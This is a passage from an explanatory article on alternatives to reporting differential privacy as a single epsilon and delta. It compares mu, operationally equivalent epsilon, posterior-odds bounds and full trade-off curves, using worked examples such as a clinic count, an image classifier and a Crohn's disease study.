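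Desfontaines's post *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, on the blog Ted is writing things, describes anger over accuracy in the years before the order. Demographers could no longer ignore the noise in their data, and people who had been reconstructing individual records from census tables no longer could. Desfontaines says the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than other methods of preventing such reconstruction did. The order leaves the confidentiality law in force, so the Bureau must still protect individual answers, but without adding noise.

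## Alternatives to a single epsilon and delta

The Census Bureau could have described its protection much better than with an ε of 19.61, without changing the noise. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, some of which replace ε and δ with a different parameter, while others state what an attacker could achieve.

### Reporting μ

Gomez and colleagues want a privacy report to consist of one or two numbers, let readers rank systems by them, and lose little information about the mechanisms people use in practice. They argue that for machine learning, μ is the only common format that meets all three requirements.

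Software first calculates the trade-off curve from the noise, the sampling rate and the number of training steps. Each point on the curve pairs a false positive rate α with the lowest possible miss rate β, and gives the value

Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. This value is the distance between two unit-variance normal distributions that would produce exactly those two error rates. The largest value on the curve is the μ to report, because any smaller μ would promise too much protection at some false positive rate.

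Readers can check μ by hand for Laplace noise. Suppose the clinic adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to its count, and an attacker guesses that the true count is 101 rather than 100 whenever the published value is above 100.5. Both error rates are then 30.3%, which gives 0.515 + 0.515 = 1.03. No other point on the curve gives a larger sum, so μ is 1.03.

A μ found in this way is always a valid limit, but it can be loose. For the Laplace noise, a μ of 1.03 means an attack could catch up to 9.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, when the true limit is 2.7%, so the protection looks weaker than it is. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking for such gaps by calculating the regret, the largest amount by which a reader of the report could underestimate the attacker's error rate.

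For the image classifier with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is 1.57 and has a regret of 0.1%, compared with 21.7% for ε and δ. Reporting ρ would not have helped, since its regret is 21.8%. A table in the same paper gives μ as 1.3, but of the two values only 1.57 fits the paper's limit of 61% on the true positive rate of attacks with a false positive rate of 10%.

Gomez and colleagues treat μ as a practically complete description of the privacy guarantee if the regret is below 1%. In that case, μ overstates the largest gap between an attack's true and false positive rates by at most two percentage points. As a rule of thumb, the regret for DP-SGD is below 1% if the noise level is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. The rule assumes Poisson sampling, so it doesn't cover developers who shuffle their data. Other developers can check the regret in seconds.

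Gomez and colleagues also compared the two curves on logarithmic scales, which show errors at very low false positive rates, and they matched closely there too.

The table shows how μ limits attacks. The ε values come from Kulynych and Honkela.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.23% | 1.9% | 15% |
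| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.48% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 5.6% | 20% | 59% |
| 2 | 10 | 14% | 37% | 76% |

An organisation can also use μ as a budget. The squares of the μs add up over successive releases, so two releases with μ = 1 have a total μ of 1.41.

Some specialists distrust μ because earlier work calculated it for DP-SGD with a formula that is exact only in the limit of infinitely many steps. For real training runs, the formula could make the protection look stronger than it was. The newer method avoids this by starting from the numerically calculated curve and rounding μ up, toward weaker protection.

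### Where μ fails

μ is a poor description of randomised response, the coin-flipping survey method. With ε = 1.1, the smallest valid μ is 1.35. At a false positive rate of 25%, ε and μ both give the correct limit on the true positive rate, 75%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the limit implied by μ is 16%, but the true limit is 3%, so μ greatly understates the survey's privacy. Gomez and colleagues report a regret of 5.8% for their own example of randomised response.

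If all that is known about a mechanism is one ε and a positive δ, no finite μ can be guaranteed for it. Such a pair permits an attack that identifies a fraction δ of members with no false positives, which every finite μ rules out. This is inconvenient for the publisher, but it lets readers learn that nobody has ruled out a catastrophic failure.

For some other methods, nobody has worked out the whole trade-off curve. Two examples are propose-test-release, which tests whether a dataset is safe before releasing a statistic with little noise, and report-noisy-max, which adds noise to several scores and publishes only the name of the item with the highest noisy score. In these cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available alongside the usual ε and δ.

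### Choosing a value of μ

An official who is used to limits on ε has no comparable experience with μ. Kulynych and Honkela (June 2026) therefore look for the μ that gives an attacker the same success as a familiar ε under pure differential privacy. One of their measures is the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, which pure differential privacy limits to e^ε. At a low false positive rate α, the matching value is

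μ = Φ⁻¹(e^ε × α) − Φ⁻¹(α)

For ε = 1 and α = 1%, this is Φ⁻¹(0.0272) − Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −1.92 + 2.33 ≈ 0.40. The result depends on how cautious the attacker is, because Gaussian noise puts no upper limit on this ratio.

| False positive rate | μ that matches ε = 1 | Highest ratio of true to false positive rate at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 9.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 0.01% | 0.26 | 33 |
| 0.001% | 0.23 | 55 |

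Suppose 1,000 of a million people are in a dataset protected with μ = 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best attack flags about 92 members but also nearly 10,000 non-members, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are members. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, about 5% of the people it flags are members, but it flags only about ten people and will often find no members. Someone who worries mainly that an attacker could flag a few people and probably be right needs a smaller μ than someone who worries about how many members an attacker finds.

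Kulynych and Honkela recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule, and μ = ε/3 where rare events don't matter. An official who would accept ε = 1 would therefore set μ at 0.2 or 0.33. At μ = 0.33, the ratio of true to false positive rates is 2.9 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, just above the 2.7 that pure differential privacy allows at ε = 1. The ratio rises to 4.2 at a false positive rate of 0.001%. At μ = 0.2, the ratio at that lower rate is 2.4, which is still below 2.7.

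The cautious rule can still suggest too large a μ. In Gomez and colleagues' conversion table, a Gaussian mechanism needs a μ of 0.18 to satisfy ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁹, slightly below the 0.2 that the rule gives. Kulynych and Honkela tabulate matches only for ε up to 2, and the rule doesn't determine which ε was acceptable in the first place.

### Operationally equivalent epsilon

Because μ isn't on the scale of ε and can be loose when the noise isn't Gaussian, Terada and colleagues (November 2026) propose reporting the *operationally equivalent ε*, the pure ε that would limit an attack to the same true positive rate at a stated false positive rate. If α is the false positive rate and t is the highest possible true positive rate, the value is

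ε_α = the larger of ln(t/α) and ln((1 − α)/(1 − t))

The two terms come from the two limits that pure differential privacy places on every attack, each solved for ε.

For the clinic's Gaussian noise with μ = 1, the best attack with a false positive rate of 5% identifies 25.95% of members. The first term is ln(0.2595/0.05), or 1.65, and the second is ln(0.95/0.7405), or 0.25, so the operationally equivalent ε is the larger, 1.65. Against this attacker, the clinic's noise protects as well as a pure guarantee of ε = 1.65, although the clinic would normally report ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

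Kulynych and Honkela instead start from ε and solve the same equation for μ. Terada and colleagues' version works for any known limit on attacks, including one derived from ρ. Unlike μ, it also ranks mechanisms correctly at each false positive rate. When they compare Laplace and Gaussian noise with equal variance, Laplace noise has the lower value at a false positive rate of 1% (1.00 against 1.66), but Gaussian noise has the lower value at 25% (0.72 against 0.93).

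A single value still depends heavily on the chosen false positive rate. For the clinic's count, it is 4.0 at a rate of 0.001%, 2.2 at 1%, 1.4 at 10% and 0.81 at 31%. A publisher could choose a high rate to make the protection look stronger, much as publishers can now choose a loose δ. Terada and colleagues reply that a false positive rate describes a recognisable attacker, while a "negligible" δ has no clear meaning for attacks. Readers can therefore challenge the choice more easily, but only if they notice the stated rate.

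They therefore suggest reporting the range of values over a stated interval. Between 1% and 10%, the values for the clinic's count run from 1.4 to 2.2. For the image classifier, μ = 1.57 implies values of about 1.8 to 3.1 over the same interval, well below its published ε of 8.

Operationally equivalent ε values are not pure differential privacy guarantees, and publishers can't add them up over several releases. They can also hide rare but severe privacy failures. For example, the procedure discussed earlier publishes each record in full with probability 10⁻⁵. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best attack on it correctly identifies barely more than 1% of members, so its operationally equivalent ε is about 0.001. Someone who saw only this figure would think the procedure almost perfectly private.

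Terada and colleagues' reporting template guards against this by also including whether the guarantee excludes catastrophic failure. It includes the original guarantee too, such as the value of ρ, so that others can account for later releases.

### How far a release can change someone's beliefs

People deciding whether to share their data need to know what others could learn about them. Under pure differential privacy, Kazan and colleagues show, a release can change an attacker's estimate of the chance that someone is in a dataset by at most

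(e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1)

whatever the attacker believed beforehand. At ε = 1, this is 24 percentage points, and the worst case is a rise from 38% to 62%.

Under approximate differential privacy, limits on an attacker's confidence hold only with a stated probability, and how tight they are depends on how they are calculated. Suppose an organisation answers a series of queries, each with a pure ε of 0.05, and the attacker starts with 50% confidence. If the organisation adds up the εs, the limit on the attacker's confidence passes 80% after 28 queries. If it uses the best possible composition theorem, the limit passes 80% only after 96 queries, but that limit holds with 95% probability.

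Knowing the kind of noise also helps. If the clinic used only ε = 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it could say with 99% probability that an attacker's confidence would not rise from 50% to above 98.8%. It could lower that limit to 94% by calculating from the Gaussian noise it actually added.

De Fondeville, of the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, proposes *relative disclosure risk* as a measure for data protection authorities. It is the largest factor by which an attack can multiply the attacker's initial estimate of the probability that someone is in the data. Because this factor has no upper limit with Gaussian noise, de Fondeville sets a minimum false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, which caps the factor at 9 or 18 respectively when μ = 1. An authority that uses this measure must therefore also choose the minimum rate, which determines how cautious an attacker it considers.

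As an alternative, De Fondeville suggests capping the true positive rate of attacks, for example at 80%. This cap is easy to understand, but at a false positive rate of 1% it would permit a μ of almost 3.2, which is weaker protection than the 2020 Census redistricting data had.

### Posterior odds in a medical study

Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, derive ε from the risk an agency will accept. They compare an attacker's odds that a person has a sensitive trait when that person's record is in the data with the odds when it isn't. Publishing statistics with pure differential privacy can multiply the ratio of these odds by at most e^(2ε). The exponent is 2ε because including the record can make an output up to e^ε times as likely if the person has the trait, and up to e^ε times less likely if they don't.

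If the agency will tolerate an increase by a factor B, it can therefore use

ε = ½ × ln B

The agency can choose a different B for each kind of attacker. Pathiraja and Reiter illustrate this with a genetic study of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. The study has 1,095 participants, about half of whom have the disease, compared with about one in 800 people in the population. An attacker who knows these figures and learns that someone took part will raise their estimate of the chance that this person is ill from 0.125% to 50% before seeing any results.

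In the example, the agency tolerates a further fivefold increase for that attacker, who has already learned so much from the person's participation. This allows an ε of 0.80. For an attacker who thinks participants are no more likely to be ill than anyone else, the agency tolerates only a doubling, which allows an ε of 0.35. It uses the smaller value to cover both attackers.

In plain words, the agency could tell participants: "If someone finds out that you are in this study, they may think there is a 50% chance that you have Crohn's disease. Our published results could raise that to at most about 67%." Participants could also learn from this wording that the fact that they took part reveals more about them than the results do, which they could not learn from ε.

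The 67% is an upper limit for every method that satisfies pure differential privacy with this ε. If the agency published only the number of ill participants, with Laplace noise, the results could raise 50% to no more than 59%. The 67% figure would then make the protection look somewhat weaker than it is.

The method does not yet cover Gaussian noise, because Pathiraja and Reiter deal only with pure differential privacy. They also assume that an attacker can learn nothing about the other participants from one person's health. This assumption is reasonable for a large study of unrelated people, but not for a small one or for patients whose records are linked.

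### One limit for several kinds of attack

Attackers often have aims other than inferring membership. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extends the trade-off curve to singling out one person's record, inferring a fact about someone, and reconstructing a record.

Their rule starts from the attacker's chance of success without the published output. With the output, the chance of success is at most the highest true positive rate on the trade-off curve when the false positive rate equals that initial chance. The attacker may know every record except the target's, as in membership inference.

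Suppose an attacker tries to learn a patient's birthday from a model trained with μ = 1. A blind guess is right one time in 365, or 0.27%. By this rule, an attack on the model can be right at most 3.8% of the time. Applying the same rule to the model's ε and δ gives a limit of 22% from ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and 90% from ε = 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁸. All three limits are valid for the same model, but the last two make its protection look far weaker than it is.

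The tighter limit can also make models more useful. Kulynych and colleagues needed about 20% less noise to reach a chosen level of risk than with earlier methods. In one test, the language model GPT-2's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of texts rose from 52% to 70%.

The attacker's average success can, however, hide harm to a few people. Kulynych and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and find that the published data would add only a tiny fraction of a percentage point to the attacker's success. But always guessing "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time, so even revealing everyone's diagnosis could add at most 0.01 percentage points, although it would expose every patient. An agency that worries about those patients should also calculate how often an attack identifies them.

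### Publishing the full profile

A publisher can avoid choosing among these summaries by releasing the whole privacy profile or trade-off curve. From either one, an analyst can calculate ε at any δ, the smallest valid μ and the limit on any attack discussed above. Terada and colleagues show that a full profile can be slightly loose for some unusual mechanisms, but a curve of the highest true positive rates is exact for all of them.

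A curve is hard to write into a rule or to compare with another curve, especially if the two cross. Gomez and colleagues therefore think that μ suits regulators better, and that full profiles or curves are useful to researchers who study mechanisms that μ describes badly.

A paper can report the full profile in little space. For one release with Gaussian noise, μ and the formula for the profile are enough. For DP-SGD, readers can recalculate the profile from the noise level, the sampling rate, the number of steps and the way batches are drawn. Gomez and colleagues did this for the image classifier, using the settings its developers had published.

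### Comparing the options

| Report | What it preserves | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε at a small δ | One point on the privacy profile | Officials with existing rules based on ε | Says little about ordinary attacks, and changes with δ |
| μ | Nearly the whole curve, if it is close to Gaussian | Regulators and machine-learning developers | Too pessimistic for Laplace noise and randomised response |
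| Operationally equivalent ε | The exact limit at one false positive rate, or a range | Readers used to pure ε | Changes with the false positive rate, and can hide rare disasters |
| Limit on posterior odds | The effect of one person's record on an attacker's odds | Agencies choosing ε, and study participants | Covers only pure differential privacy so far |
| Limit on the change in belief, or relative disclosure risk | The largest shift in an attacker's estimate | Participants and data protection authorities | Needs a failure rate or a minimum false positive rate when the noise is Gaussian |
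| Attack success compared with a blind guess | One limit for several kinds of attack | Risk assessors | An average can hide harm to a few people |
| Full profile or curve | Everything, or very nearly | Researchers | Hard to read, and gives no single ranking |

None of the papers that propose these formats tests them on non-specialists. The closest evidence, from Nanayakkara and colleagues on odds and Franzen and colleagues on percentages, is mixed. Kazan and colleagues drew on earlier studies of readers for their explanations but did not test the wording. The intended readers of μ are mostly officials and engineers, and no one has tested whether they would judge a system more accurately from μ = 1 than from ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.
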